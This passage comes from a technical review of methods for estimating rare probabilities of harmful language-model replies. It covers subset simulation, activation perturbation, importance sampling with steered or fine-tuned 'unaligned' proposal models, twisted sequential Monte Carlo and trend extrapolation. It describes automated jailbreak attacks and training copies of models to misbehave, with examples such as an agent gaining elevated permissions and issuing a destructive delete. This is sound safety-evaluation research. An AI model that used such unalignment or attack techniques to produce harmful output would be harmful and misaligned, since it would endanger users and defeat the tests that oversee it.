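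To check the estimates, Eshra and colleagues ran the method five times in each of four settings and compared the results with plain sampling. In all four, the average of the five runs fell inside the 95% interval from plain sampling. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities covered by that comparison. The lowest probability they report is about 0.0002, so the study doesn't show how well the method would work at one in a million. They also warn that if many walkers have exactly the same score, more than a tenth may meet the new level, but the estimate will still use a factor of 0.1 for that level.

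All these probabilities are relative to the prompt distribution that the surrogate defines. For Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, swapping the surrogate changed the estimate by a factor of nearly 60. The formula that produces the prompts matters just as much. In a comparison on 100 random draws, the same model's median reply reached the 20,003-token limit under Eshra and colleagues' formula but was 592 tokens long under a simpler one. They accept this dependence and describe their figures as controlled reference measures, not estimates of how often the behaviour occurs in deployment.

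A fixed surrogate allows comparisons between models, since they all face the same prompts. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, the probability of a very long reply ranged from 0.0013 to 1.0 across ten open-weight models. (The paper's text gives the lower end as 0.0039, but one of its tables contains the smaller figure.) That ranking may not hold for ordinary users. Claude's provider ran a safety filter that blocked 73% of the reference prompts, which suggests that they bear little resemblance to normal traffic. For Claude and GPT-5.4, Eshra and colleagues used the providers' default sampling, which made the replies random, so those figures average over possible replies as well as over prompts.

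### Replacing the hand-made score

Reply length is a natural progress score, since 10,000 tokens is closer to 20,000 than 500 is. There is no such obvious score for harmful replies. In June 2026, Wang and colleagues replaced the hand-made score with one based on a learned representation, the list of numbers that a neural network computes for an input. They found where labelled failures and normal cases lie in that representation, then scored each new case by how far it lies towards the failures. The rest of the procedure is ordinary subset simulation.

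Wang and colleagues first tried their method on a classifier of handwritten digits, to estimate how often a random disturbance of the image changes the classifier's answer. Testing a million disturbances of each of 100 images gave a reference value of 0.00403 for the average probability. Five versions of the learned score gave averages between 0.00402 and 0.00403. Subset simulation with a conventional score and settings from earlier work gave 0.0096, more than twice the reference value, which Wang and colleagues attribute to a badly placed threshold.

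The digit test is good evidence that the learned scores give accurate estimates, but poor evidence that they reduce the number of queries. They took between 661,000 and 715,000 queries per image, compared with a million for the reference values. At a probability of 0.004, plain sampling needs about 25,000 queries for a relative error of 10%.

For the language-model experiment, an automated attacker worked on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for 20 turns on each of 2,016 tasks, about half of them harmful. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model trained to recognise unsafe text, acted as judge. The attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time, which is not rare at all. The rarity comes from an assumption about who uses the model. Wang and colleagues suppose that a fraction η of users are hostile and that everyone else contributes practically nothing:

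probability of harm = η × success rate of the attacks.

If η, the assumed share of hostile users, is 0.001 and the attacks succeed 10% of the time, the probability is 0.0001. Doubling η doubles the result. An evaluator who accepts the formula could also measure how often attacks succeed without splitting and multiply by η, which is how Wang and colleagues compute their reference values.

Their best score was a reply's position along the direction in which the judge's internal representations vary most. A high position doesn't guarantee harm, so subset simulation estimates the probability of a stand-in event, that the position exceeds a threshold. Labelled data then supply a correction:

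probability of harm = probability of a high score × precision / recall.

Precision is the share of high-scoring replies that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful replies that score high. Suppose a reply has a 0.00003 probability of scoring high, precision is 90%, and recall is 30%. The corrected estimate of the probability of a harmful reply is 0.00003 × 0.9/0.3, or 0.00009.

Over five attack turns and values of η from 0.001 to 0.1, the corrected estimates differed from the reference values by 2.6% on average. The reference values are uncertain, with 95% intervals or similar bootstrap ranges that extend 27.9% either side on average. Wang and colleagues note that the 2.6% figure therefore does not measure the distance from the truth. The figure also comes from the best of the score variants they compared on the same data. The best variants of the other five kinds of score differed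 from the reference values by 2.8% to about 4,000%, and the kind that had done well on digits differed by 57%. They propose a rule for choosing among scores in advance, but it is based on these same six kinds.

The agreement also seems to be partly built in. Precision and recall share a numerator, the number of harmful, high-scoring replies, so dividing precision by recall leaves the number of harmful replies in the labelled data divided by the number of high-scoring ones. The reference value is η times the labelled rate of harm, so that rate appears to enter both the estimate and the reference value. The comparison then mainly tests whether subset simulation recovers the probability of a high score, and whether harmless replies stay below the threshold.

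On a second set of attacks, generated in a different style, the score and correction from the first set gave an estimate about 42% too low at η = 0.001. After Wang and colleagues refitted the correction on labelled data from the new attacks, the error fell to 2.93%. The score therefore still worked on the new attacks, but the correction needed new labels, which would already show how often the attacks succeed.

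Wang and colleagues also prove a limit on overestimation that holds at whatever level the evaluator stops. Under an assumption about the pass rates, there is 95% confidence that the estimate is less than 20 times the true probability of the event being simulated. This limit is loose, and it does not cover underestimates, which are the more dangerous mistake in a safety test.

### Perturbing internal states

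In July 2026, Parulekar and Liu published gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), a method in which the walk perturbs the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes to produce an output, rather than the prompt. They tested it on Wu and Hilton's benchmark, where the task is to estimate the probability that a random prompt makes a particular token the model's most likely output. The models have one, two or four layers, and the true probabilities lie between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵.

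Each walker is a list of 512 activations from the last layer, just before the model converts them into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The progress score is the target token's score minus the highest score of any other token. Once this margin reaches zero, no other token scores higher than the target, and the event has occurred. The method keeps the top 40% of 2,000 walkers at each level, so estimating a probability of one in a billion takes about 23 levels.

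After each round of copying, every walker takes 900 steps. This is practical because each step requires running only the final stage of the model. Each proposed step is guided towards the direction in which the density of activations rises fastest, which keeps the walkers away from activations that the model would almost never produce. In tuning tests, unguided steps at their best settings typically had about twice the loss of guided steps at theirs, even when the unguided walkers took twice as many steps.

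To decide whether to accept a step, the algorithm needs the probability density before and after it. Eshra and colleagues chose their distribution, so they know its density, but nobody has a formula for the distribution of a model's activations. Parulekar and Liu therefore estimate it from 65,536 activations produced by random prompts. They rescale the activations to have equal variance and no correlation, then fit a bell-shaped curve with heavier tails than a normal distribution to each number. The resulting probability estimate is relative to this fitted distribution, so it matches the probability over prompts only if the fit is good. A walker can also end up at activations that no actual prompt produces.

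The fit matters most far out in the tails, where there are almost no data. Parulekar and Liu tested several curves on 12 target tokens for each of three prompt distributions. On hexadecimal text, one of the three, an ordinary bell curve produced estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 92% of the tokens. Their default curve did so for 8%, and a curve with still heavier tails did so for none. A curve that lets several activations be extreme together also reduced the 8% to zero, so treating activations as independent seems to be part of the problem. The choice of curve mattered much less for the other two distributions.

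Repeating the method does not reveal such errors. For a given token, the typical spread between runs was at most a factor of about 1.3, but across tokens the errors spread by factors of between 5 and more than 1,000. An evaluator who ran GA-AMLS five times and got similar answers could easily trust an estimate that was wrong by orders of magnitude.

### Scoring estimates that may be zero

Comparing methods over such a range of probabilities requires a measure of error, or loss, and the obvious choices work badly. Squared error barely penalises an estimate of zero for a one-in-a-billion event. Comparing logarithms treats rare and common events alike, but the loss is infinite when the estimate is zero, as it often is for methods that search for prompts. The loss that Wu and Hilton used is also infinite when the estimate is zero. They work around this by adjusting the estimates using the true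 probabilities, which an evaluator would not have in practice.

Parulekar and Liu propose a loss that stays finite. For a true probability p and an estimate e, it is

loss = ∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, from t = p to t = e.

The integral adds up the distance from the truth between the true value and the estimate, giving more weight to values near zero. The small constant ε keeps that weight from becoming infinite at zero. The exponent α determines how steeply the weight rises, and so how much more the loss penalises an underestimate than an overestimate. Before averaging over tokens, Parulekar and Liu multiply each loss by p^(α−2), so that being wrong by a factor of ten gives about the same loss for a rare event as for a more common one. The losses below leave out the tiny effect of ε.

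| Estimate | Loss at α = 1.5 | Loss at α = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times too high | 3.0 | 1.4 |
| 10 times too low | 3.0 | 6.7 |
| 1,000 times too high | 59 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 times too low | 59 | 992 |

At α = 1.5, underestimates and overestimates by the same factor receive the same penalty. At α = 2, the penalty for an estimate 1,000 times too low is about 170 times the penalty for one 1,000 times too high. With the ε that Parulekar and Liu use at α = 2, the penalty for an estimate of zero is about 3,000 if the true probability is one in a billion, and about 30 million if it is one in 100,000. These penalties are finite, but they depend on ε, and so does the measured performance of any method that often returns zero.

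The strongest alternative to GA-AMLS on this benchmark is Wu and Hilton's quadratic logit decomposition, which recombines parts of different activations and tends to overestimate. The average losses show a clear reversal.

| Model | GA-AMLS, α = 1.5 | Rival, α = 1.5 | GA-AMLS, α = 2 | Rival, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 17.3 | 67.3 | 670 | 7.9 |
| Two layers | 50.8 | 53.7 | 20,500 | 2,017 |
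| Four layers | 27.6 | 47.0 | 4,547 | 857 |

GA-AMLS's estimates are less biased than the rival method's, but they vary more, and some are thousands of times too low. At α = 1.5 its smaller bias gives it the lower loss, though the two-layer result is close to a tie. At α = 2 a few severe underestimates dominate its average loss, while the rival method's tendency to overestimate adds very little to its own. For the one-layer model, GA-AMLS's loss at α = 2 was 11 on one prompt distribution and 2,053 on the hexadecimal one.

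The reversal therefore depends as much on how heavily the loss penalises each kind of mistake as on the quality of the methods. Parulekar and Liu suggest α = 1.5 for neutral comparisons and values from 3 to 6 for audits of catastrophic risk, where a false alarm does much less harm than a missed danger. But overestimating every probability is a crude form of caution. Multiplying every GA-AMLS estimate for the one-layer model by a few hundred would also have cut the method's average loss at α = 2 to single figures, although choosing the right multiplier requires knowing the true probabilities.

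Even the result at α = 1.5 is less certain than the averages suggest, because the reference values for the rarest tokens are based on only a few hits. When Parulekar and Liu removed the tokens with the fewest hits, GA-AMLS no longer consistently outperformed the competing method, especially on the two-layer model. It still did better on tokens with 50 to 200 hits, which are also rare (roughly one to five in 100 million) but have more reliable reference values.

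GA-AMLS is also slow for such small models. One estimate on the two-layer model took 408 seconds, compared with 1.3 seconds for the rival method and one to two minutes for the methods that search for prompts. Parulekar and Liu have not tested it on larger models, natural prompts or whole replies. Whole replies would require a different progress score, because the margin between one token and its competitors cannot show whether a full reply is harmful.

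## The case for sampling from an altered model, or extrapolating

In 2024, Wu and Hilton built a benchmark of random prompts and used it to compare two other ways of estimating the probability of rare events. Their summary of the work, *Low probability estimation in language models*, calls these importance sampling and activation extrapolation. For importance sampling, they drew prompts from a new distribution that made the model much more likely to output a chosen token, then reweighted the results to the original distribution. One version used gradients to set the new distribution separately at each position in the prompt, and another found its prompts with a Markov chain. For activation extrapolation, they modelled how the network's activations vary and calculated the token's probability from that model, so they could get an estimate without finding any prompt that produced the token.

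The study is now mostly of historical interest because its models were tiny and many of its prompts were strings of unrelated words. But researchers have since applied both ideas to whole replies from ordinary chat models. Those who use importance sampling now usually alter the model instead of the prompt, and those who extrapolate start from failures they can measure.

### Sampling from a model that misbehaves more often

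In importance sampling, the evaluator draws N replies from the altered model, or proposal model, and each hit counts according to its importance weight:

estimate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_N h_N) / N, where wᵢ = P(xᵢ | c) / Q(xᵢ | c).

P is the original model's probability of the reply, Q is the proposal model's, and hᵢ is the judge's verdict, as before. If the proposal model writes a certain harmful reply 500 times as often as the original, each appearance counts as 1/500 of a hit.

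The estimate is unbiased because a harmful reply x turns up with probability Q(x) and is weighted by P(x)/Q(x), so it contributes P(x) on average. Summing over all harmful replies gives p. This holds as long as the proposal model can produce every harmful reply that the original can. Language models normally give every token some probability, so this condition is easy to meet, although a sampling setting that cuts off unlikely tokens can break it.

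Sampling from an altered model can find behaviours that splitting would usually miss, because splitting can copy a promising prefix only after the original model has produced it. Suppose a harmful reply has to begin with a word that the original model picks once in a million times. A population of 1,000 walkers then has a 0.1% chance of producing that word even once. A proposal model can pick the word half the time, and a factor of 0.000002 in the importance weight corrects for the difference. The samples are also independent, so the evaluator doesn't have to account for copies that share an ancestor.

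### Rarity and coverage

A proposal model can misbehave constantly and still give a poor estimate. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, show why by splitting the variance into two parts. If r is the probability that the proposal model shows the behaviour, then

(relative error)² = (1/N) × [(1 − r)/r + D/r].

The first part comes from the scarcity of hits and is zero if every reply is a hit. The second comes from uneven coverage, which D, the chi-square divergence, measures. Each harmful reply makes up a share of the original model's total probability of misbehaving and a share of the proposal model's. D is computed by dividing the first share by the second, subtracting 1, squaring the result and averaging over the proposal model's hits. It is zero when the proposal model makes every harmful reply more likely by the same factor.

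Suppose a model complies with a harmful request in two ways. It answers directly with probability 0.0008, and it refuses but then answers anyway with probability 0.0002, so it complies with total probability p = 0.001. Each of the three proposal models below misbehaves half the time. For simplicity, all replies of the same kind have the same importance weight.

| Model sampled | Answers directly | Refuses, then answers | Relative error, 1,000 samples |
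|---|---|---|---|
| Original (plain sampling) | 0.0008 | 0.0002 | 100% |
| Even proposal | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3% |
| Uneven proposal | 0.499 | 0.001 | 20% |
| Very uneven proposal | 0.49999 | 0.00001 | 200% |

The last row is the dangerous one. In 99% of attempts, none of the 1,000 sampled replies refuses and then answers. The evaluator sees about 500 hits with identical weights and gets an estimate close to 0.0008, which looks very precise but is 20% too low. In the other 1% of attempts, a single such reply adds 0.02 to the estimate, twenty times the true probability. These rare overestimates bring the average up to the true probability.

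An evaluator who uses a proposal model therefore has to assume that it covers all the important ways of misbehaving, and can't confirm this from the samples. If the proposal model almost never misbehaves in one of these ways, the evaluator sees no sign of it.

### How small differences multiply

Long replies make even coverage hard to achieve. The importance weight of a reply is the product of the ratios at each of its tokens:

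w = [P(x₁ | c) / Q(x₁ | c)] × [P(x₂ | c, x₁) / Q(x₂ | c, x₁)] × … × [P(xₖ | c, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁) / Q(xₖ | c, x₁, …, xₖ₋₁)].

If the original model's probability is 5% higher than the proposal model's at each of 200 tokens, the weight is 1.05²⁰⁰, or about 17,000. If it is 1% higher at each token, the weight is about 7 over 200 tokens but more than 400 million over 2,000.

Suppose that p, the true probability of misbehaviour, is 0.0001 and the proposal model misbehaves half the time. The weights of its misbehaving replies then average 0.0002. If one misbehaving reply in a sample of 1,000 has a weight 17,000 times that average, it adds about 0.0034 to the estimate, which is 34 times p.

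Differences in opposite directions partly cancel. If each of the 200 ratios were randomly 5% higher or lower, the weight would typically change by a factor of only about two. Differences that persist in one direction through a whole reply are the problem, and they can arise because a proposal model is deliberately made to differ from the original.

### Steering the activations

Angell and colleagues build their proposal models by activation steering. They collect examples of safe and unsafe text and average the model's internal activations at one layer over each set. The difference between the two averages is a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations as the model generates text makes harmful replies more likely, and a larger multiple strengthens the effect.

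A hard push makes hits common, but it also leads to replies that the original model would hardly ever write. Angell and colleagues have two ways of staying closer to the original. The first is to draw each token from a mixture of the two models:

Q(next token) = (1 − α) × steered probability + α × original probability.

The mixture never gives a token less than α times its original probability, so no single token can multiply the weight by more than 1/α. The weight of a long reply can still become very large, since with α = 0.5 it can double at every token. The second way is to switch back to the original model after a set number of tokens. The two models are identical from then on, so every later ratio is exactly 1. With α = 0.5 and a switch after ten tokens, no reply of any length can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

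Switching back suits behaviours that depend mostly on the opening words, such as whether the model refuses. It would help much less with a failure that begins 300 tokens into a reply, because the steering would have to last that long and the ratios would multiply over all 300 tokens.

The evaluator still has to choose the steering strength, the mixture and the switching point. Angell and colleagues generate replies under many random combinations of these settings, then pick the combination that gives the harmful replies the highest log-probability. They weight each reply to correct for sampling it from an altered model instead of the original. Harmless replies get no weight, so they can't choose a combination until some of the random ones have produced harmful replies. They ran the search on a tenth of their 313 harmful requests and used the resulting proposal model for all of them, which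 spreads the search's computation across the full set.

They report that this matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough to estimate a probability of around 0.0001. The evidence is weakest for probabilities that low, because the reference values come from 10,000 plain samples, which would contain only one hit on average and so have a relative error of about 100%. Below that level, the plain samples provide almost nothing to compare with, so they could not have confirmed the estimate of 0.00000013 for a question about xenophobic attitudes, although it could be right.

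### Changing the parameters

Yang and colleagues change the model's parameters instead of its activations. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to misbehave while keeping it as close to the original as possible. Training has the advantage that one change to the parameters alters the next-token probabilities after every prefix in a coordinated way. It is also more flexible than adding a fixed vector.

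In each round, the program draws a batch of replies from the current proposal model and adjusts the parameters to increase

objective = average over the batch of (S − λR).

S is the surrogate, a signal that should rise as the behaviour becomes more likely. The judge's verdict can't serve as S because practically every reply scores 0 at the start, which gives no direction in which to move. Yang and colleagues instead build S from the model's own probabilities. If the behaviour is using a certain word, for example, S is the log-probability that the word comes next, averaged over all positions. This number changes smoothly with the parameters, even if the word never appears.

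The surrogate can be broader than the behaviour itself. Yang and colleagues give the example of an agent that gains elevated permissions and then issues a destructive delete command. It may be hard to write a smooth signal for the whole sequence, but S could reward the delete command alone, because the failure can't happen without it. Many runs would then lack the permissions and count as misses, which only wastes samples. A surrogate that is too narrow does more harm. If it ignores one route to the behaviour, the proposal model may almost stop taking that route, and the rest of the procedure won't restore it.

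R is the regulariser, which penalises distance from the original model. At each position in a reply, it compares the two models' probabilities for every token u in the vocabulary:

R = sum over positions of [sum over tokens u of Q(u) × log(Q(u) / P(u))].

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original model's next-token distribution to the proposal model's. The penalty uses R, even though D enters the variance, because R can be measured from a batch. R depends mainly on replies that the proposal model does write. The largest contributions to D come from harmful replies that the proposal model almost never writes, so a batch will usually miss them and underestimate D.

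The number λ sets the balance between the two. When Yang and colleagues fixed it too low, the proposal model collapsed onto a few replies that the surrogate favoured, and the estimates came out far too small. When they fixed it too high, there were hardly any hits. They therefore let the program adjust λ after every round, using the effective sample size ratio of the batch:

ratio = (sum of weights)² / (B × sum of squared weights),

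where B is the number of replies. The ratio is 1 if all the weights are equal. For ten replies, one of which weighs ten times as much as each of the others, it falls to 0.33. A ratio below its target makes λ rise, and a ratio above it makes λ fall. Once a tenth of the batch are hits, the program calculates the ratio from the hits alone.

After training the proposal model, the evaluator draws new replies from it and applies the ordinary importance-sampling formula. A bad surrogate or a badly chosen λ can therefore increase the variance enormously, but it does not bias the estimate.

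To check their estimates, Yang and colleagues needed behaviours whose probabilities they could establish independently, down to one in a billion. They chose the appearance of a particular token anywhere in the reply. During an ordinary run, the original model calculates that token's probability at every position, even when it draws a different token. Adding up these probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all, so even a run without the token is informative. For the rarest tokens, this gave reference values with relative errors of about 1%. Across more than 300 events on GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2 model, they report large efficiency gains over plain sampling, averaging more than 800-fold for single tokens with probabilities below one in ten million.

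The reference values are much better than those of Angell and colleagues, but the behaviours are much simpler. The log-probability of a token is a nearly ideal surrogate for its appearance. Harmful advice can take thousands of forms, and nobody has shown that a surrogate for it would favour them all. Yang and colleagues say they chose informative surrogates to isolate the problem of training the proposal model. They also warn that the effective sample size can stay high while the proposal model misses a whole class of harmful replies. This can happen because the replies that do appear can have almost equal weights, and it is the problem described in the last row of the table.

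### How faithful proposal models are in practice

In *PosteriorBench*, Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared proposal models' harmful replies with the original model's, whereas proposal models are usually judged by their estimates. They sampled 50 million replies of up to 50 tokens to each of 20 prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model, and searched them for seven easily recognised features, such as a swear word or a Chinese character. This gave them large sets of true examples for behaviours with probabilities from about 0.1 down to 0.00001. They then built proposal models by several methods, required each one to show the behaviour at least 10% of the time, and measured how closely its examples of the behaviour resembled the original model's.

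Their measure of coverage is another KL divergence. It averages, over the true examples, the logarithm of how much more probable each one is among the original model's hits than among the proposal model's, so zero means a perfect match. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2018), in *The Sample Size Required in Importance Sampling*, showed that the number of samples needed grows roughly as e raised to the power of this divergence. A divergence of 3 requires about 20 hits, and a divergence of 25 requires tens of billions.

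Most of the proposal models did badly. One task was to find replies containing a certain swear word when the question was what "get sandbagged" means. The original model uses the word in about one in 18,000 replies to that question.

| Proposal model | Model runs used to build it | Divergence (coverage) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model fine-tuned on true examples | 3.7 million | 3.1 |
| Original model with the best of several system prompts | 19,000 | 25.1 |
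| Steered model | 33,000 | 50.0, the maximum score |

The steered model's sample reply was a string of broken words that included the swear word. It counts as a hit, but the original model would almost never write it. The fine-tuned model came far closer, but it took as many runs as plain sampling would need to measure the same probability to within about 7%.

The pattern held across the 21 tasks. Prompting and steering stopped improving after about 100,000 runs. Fine-tuning on true examples caught up after about a million and kept improving, but it needs a supply of hits, which are scarce. Xun and colleagues conclude that no method they tested was both efficient and faithful. Every method did worse when they tested replies of up to 2,048 tokens for behaviours such as false claims to have a body, partly because the divergence adds up from token to token, just as the ratios in the importance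 weight multiply.

Xun and colleagues did find that one of Angell and colleagues' techniques helped. Blending a proposal model with the original for the first few tokens, then letting the original finish the reply, improved both coverage and realism for every method they combined with it. Sampling from a mixture of up to 16 system prompts also covered more of the true examples than using the single best prompt. Iterative Unalignment may perform better than the study's results suggest, because Xun and colleagues did not test it and it uses a richer signal than the yes-or-no labels they allowed.

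### Steering and copying together

An evaluator can combine an altered model with copying by using twisted sequential Monte Carlo. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) applied this method to language models in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*. It maintains a population of walkers, steers each one token by token, and copies or drops them according to their weights.

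The steering comes from a twist function, ψ, which assigns a number to every prefix. The proposal model picks each next token with probability proportional to the original probability times the twist of the resulting prefix. Ideally the twist would equal the prefix value, the true probability that the prefix ends in the behaviour. Suppose a reply can begin with either "Sure" or "Sorry":

| First word | Original probability | Prefix value | Product | Steered probability |
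|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.009 | 91% |
| Sorry | 0.9 | 0.001 | 0.0009 | 9% |

The steered model begins with "Sure" nine times in ten, compared with once in ten for the original. It begins with "Sorry" in 9% of replies, matching the share of harmful replies that start that way. With a perfect twist, the proposal model would produce only harmful replies, in the same proportions as the original model produces them.

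A real twist is an approximation that a small network has to learn, and copying makes up for some of its errors. At each token, a walker's weight changes by the factor

[sum over tokens u of P(u | prefix) × ψ(prefix + u)] / ψ(prefix).

If ψ is the exact prefix value, the numerator and denominator are equal, so the factor is 1 and no copying is needed. If the twist overestimates a prefix's value, the factor falls below 1, and the next round of copying is likely to replace that walker with a better one. The program sets the twist of the empty reply to 1 and replaces the final twist with the judge's verdict. The product of the population's average factors is then the estimate of p.

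Learning the twist is the hard part. Zhao and colleagues use contrastive twist learning, which raises the twist on prefixes of replies that show the behaviour and lowers it on prefixes that the current twist favours too much. If the only signal is the judge's yes or no, raising the twist requires replies that show the behaviour, and at a probability of 0.00001 the original model produces an average of one in every 100,000 replies. Kim, Nam and colleagues (2025) found in *Improving Constrained Language Generation via Self-Distilled Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* that learning struggles when the original model is unlikely to produce the desired text. They use self-distillation, training the model on its own steered output so that the desired text becomes more likely each round. Because they wanted better text rather than a probability estimate, an evaluator who borrowed the idea would have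 to keep the original model and weight every sample back to it.

In *Adaptive Multilevel Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo for Rare Events Estimation in Language Models* (August 2026), Liu, Wu, Summa and Zheng address the shortage of hits differently. According to Xun and colleagues, the method uses a classifier's score as a curriculum, training the twist on replies with progressively higher scores. For toxic stories, the first stage might target mildly unpleasant ones. The improved twist then produces worse stories often enough to learn from, and the process repeats until it reaches the target. The method borrows the rising levels of subset simulation, but uses them to train a proposal model rather than to multiply pass rates. Xun and colleagues left it out of their comparison because it needs a graded score. Two months later, all four were among the five people who proposed the weighted ensemble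 for language models.

Copying corrects a twist that is too high much more easily than one that is too low. If the twist is wrongly near zero for a prefix, the steered model will rarely produce that prefix, so there will usually be no walker to copy. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo therefore still relies on coverage, like any method that samples from an altered model.

### A random walk through whole replies

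In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) use a Markov chain instead of training a proposal model. Their chain moves through complete replies, whereas earlier chains in this field moved through prompts or activations. Physicists call this path sampling because each state of the chain is an entire path.

The walk aims at a tilted version of the original distribution, in which a reply's probability is proportional to

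P(x | c) × e^(s × score(x)).

At s = 0 this is the original model, and as s rises the walk spends more time on high-scoring replies. In a simple form of the walk, the program cuts the current reply at a random point, keeps the prefix, and has the original model write a new ending of the same length. If the score goes up, the program accepts the new reply. If the score drops by d, it accepts with probability e^(−s × d), so with s = 2 and a drop of 0.5 the chance is 37%. The token probabilities cancel out of this rule because the original model wrote both endings, so the program needs only the two scores.

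To turn such walks into a probability, the evaluator needs to know how much more frequent the tilt has made high scores. Evaluators usually run walks at several values of s, starting from zero and spaced closely enough that neighbouring walks visit many of the same scores. Each overlap gives the ratio between one tilt and the next, and multiplying the ratios leads back to the original model. One set of walks can therefore map the whole distribution of a score, including scores too high for plain sampling to reach. According to Yang and colleagues, Dorman's team did this for properties such as readability and the log-probability of the output.

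Path sampling keeps some of the appeal of splitting, since it needs no training and, in this form, the original model writes every token. But the walk can miss part of the behaviour, as the chains in subset simulation can. Suppose a model can reveal a password either in plain English or in a coded poem. A walk that has found the English version may never reach the poem, because everything in between scores zero. The evaluator would see consistently high scores and would have to assume that the walk had visited every separate region that matters. Yang and colleagues raise this objection to local changes, and in their tests the method found no hits for events with verified probabilities below about 0.00001.

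### Extending a trend

Extrapolating from more common events can give a positive estimate without producing the behaviour, which none of these sampling methods can do. It can also make predictions about prompts that nobody has sent yet.

A developer tests a model on a few thousand prompts, but after release users send it billions, and some of those will be riskier than any in the test. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates how much riskier. It starts from each prompt's elicitation probability, the probability that the prompt produces the behaviour. Jones and colleagues found that the largest elicitation probabilities in a sample grow in a regular way with the number of prompts, so a developer can fit the pattern on a small test and extrapolate to a large deployment.

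Suppose the riskiest of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, the riskiest of 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest of 10,000 has about 10⁻⁴·⁵. Each time the number of prompts grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a quarter. If this continues, the riskiest of a million prompts will have a probability of about 0.003, or about one failure in 300 tries, even though a test of 10,000 prompts with one reply each would almost certainly have shown no failures.

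The forecast needs elicitation probabilities, which are tiny and hard to measure for anything as loosely defined as harm. For one exact string of text, an evaluator can multiply the token probabilities. For dangerous information, Jones and colleagues used the presence of keywords as a proxy. Angell and colleagues see their method as a way to avoid such hand-made proxies. They estimate each prompt's risk by importance sampling, then apply extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, to predict both the average and the worst risk on untested prompts. Extrapolating over prompts can therefore complement sampling, because it can use estimates from any method, including splitting.

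Developers can check part of a forecast by fitting the pattern on 1,000 prompts and comparing it with the next 9,000, but they can't check the part that matters most, which lies beyond the data. If one prompt in 100,000 contained a phrase that made the model fail half the time, a test of 10,000 prompts would have a 90% chance of containing no such prompt. The other prompts would still give the smooth pattern above and the forecast of 0.003, but a million prompts would include about ten with a failure probability of 0.5.

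In logit path extrapolation, a method from 2026, the evaluator measures failure rates under conditions where failure is common, fits a line to them, and extends the line to the conditions of interest. For example, a dial might make a model more prone to fail, with the original model at 0. At settings 5, 4 and 3, the failure rates are 10%, 1% and 0.1%. The evaluator can measure these rates with 10,000 plain samples at each setting, which would give about 1,000, 100 and 10 failures. Each step down cuts the rate tenfold, so the line reaches one in a million at 0. Plain sampling would need 100 million runs to estimate that rate with a relative error of 10%.

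The saving depends entirely on the line staying straight over the three unmeasured steps. If the rate fell tenfold on the first step but only threefold on each of the other two, the true probability would be about 11 times the forecast, yet the three measured points would be the same. An importance-sampling estimate with good coverage gets closer to the truth as the evaluator adds samples, but more samples at settings 5, 4 and 3 would only estimate the line's position more precisely.

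## Whether copying biases the estimate

Copying the promising replies and dropping many of the others does not make the estimate too high on average, because the weights correct for it. Averaged over repeated runs, a weighted ensemble's estimate equals the true probability exactly, however few walkers it has and however poor its progress score. The proof is short and also shows which changes to the method would introduce a bias.

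### Why weighted copying is unbiased

The proof follows one quantity through the run. Multiply each walker's weight by its prefix value, the true probability that the prefix ends in the behaviour, and add up the results:

S = w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_N v_N.

S cannot be calculated during a run because the prefix values are unknown. But at the start, every walker is an empty reply with prefix value p, and the weights sum to 1, so S equals p. At the end, every reply is complete, so its prefix value is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise, and S equals the estimate. It remains to show that neither extending the walkers nor copying them changes S on average.

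Extending the walkers doesn't change S on average, because the weights stay fixed and the value of each prefix stays the same on average. Suppose a prefix has a value of 0.02. The model continues it with "Sure" 10% of the time, which raises the value to 0.11, and with "Sorry" 90% of the time, which lowers it to 0.01. The average is 0.1 × 0.11 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.02. This works for every prefix because a prefix's value is by definition an average over everything the original model might write next. It would fail if any other model wrote the tokens.

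Now take copying. A group with total weight W receives n places. Each draw picks walker i with probability wᵢ/W and gives the copy a weight of W/n, so the group's expected contribution to S after n draws is

n × [sum over walkers i of (wᵢ/W) × (W/n) × vᵢ] = sum over walkers i of wᵢvᵢ.

n and W cancel, leaving the group's old contribution. In the ten-walker example, the promising group had two walkers of weight 0.1. If their prefix values are 0.3 and 0.1, the group contributes 0.04 to S. After five draws at a weight of 0.04 each, its contribution ranges from 0.02 to 0.06, depending on which prefixes are drawn, and averages 0.04.

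So whatever the current population, the expected value of S after the next step equals its present value, which makes S a martingale. Because this holds at every step, the average of S at the end equals its value at the start, and the average estimate is p. Liu and colleagues state this result for language models with any finite number of walkers, and credit earlier work with proofs for more general settings.

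The proof doesn't require the copies to be independent. It only adds up averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages even when the terms are closely related. Five copies of one prefix tend to succeed or fail together, which affects the variance of the estimate but not its mean. Even if a programming error gave all five the same random numbers, and therefore identical endings, the mean would still be right.

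A bad progress score doesn't bias the estimate either. The score only decides which walkers share a group and how many places each group gets, and both drop out of the calculation of the estimate's mean. An evaluator could score replies by their number of commas and still get an unbiased estimate, though probably a very noisy one. The evaluator can also choose the groups based on the current walkers, because the proof takes the current population as given.

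Avoiding bias does require two rules. First, the program has to draw walkers within a group in proportion to their weights. If it always kept the more promising of the two prefixes above, the group would contribute 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06 every time, which is 50% too much. Second, it has to keep at least one walker in every occupied group, because otherwise the estimate leaves out all the harm that the dropped group's replies would have led to.

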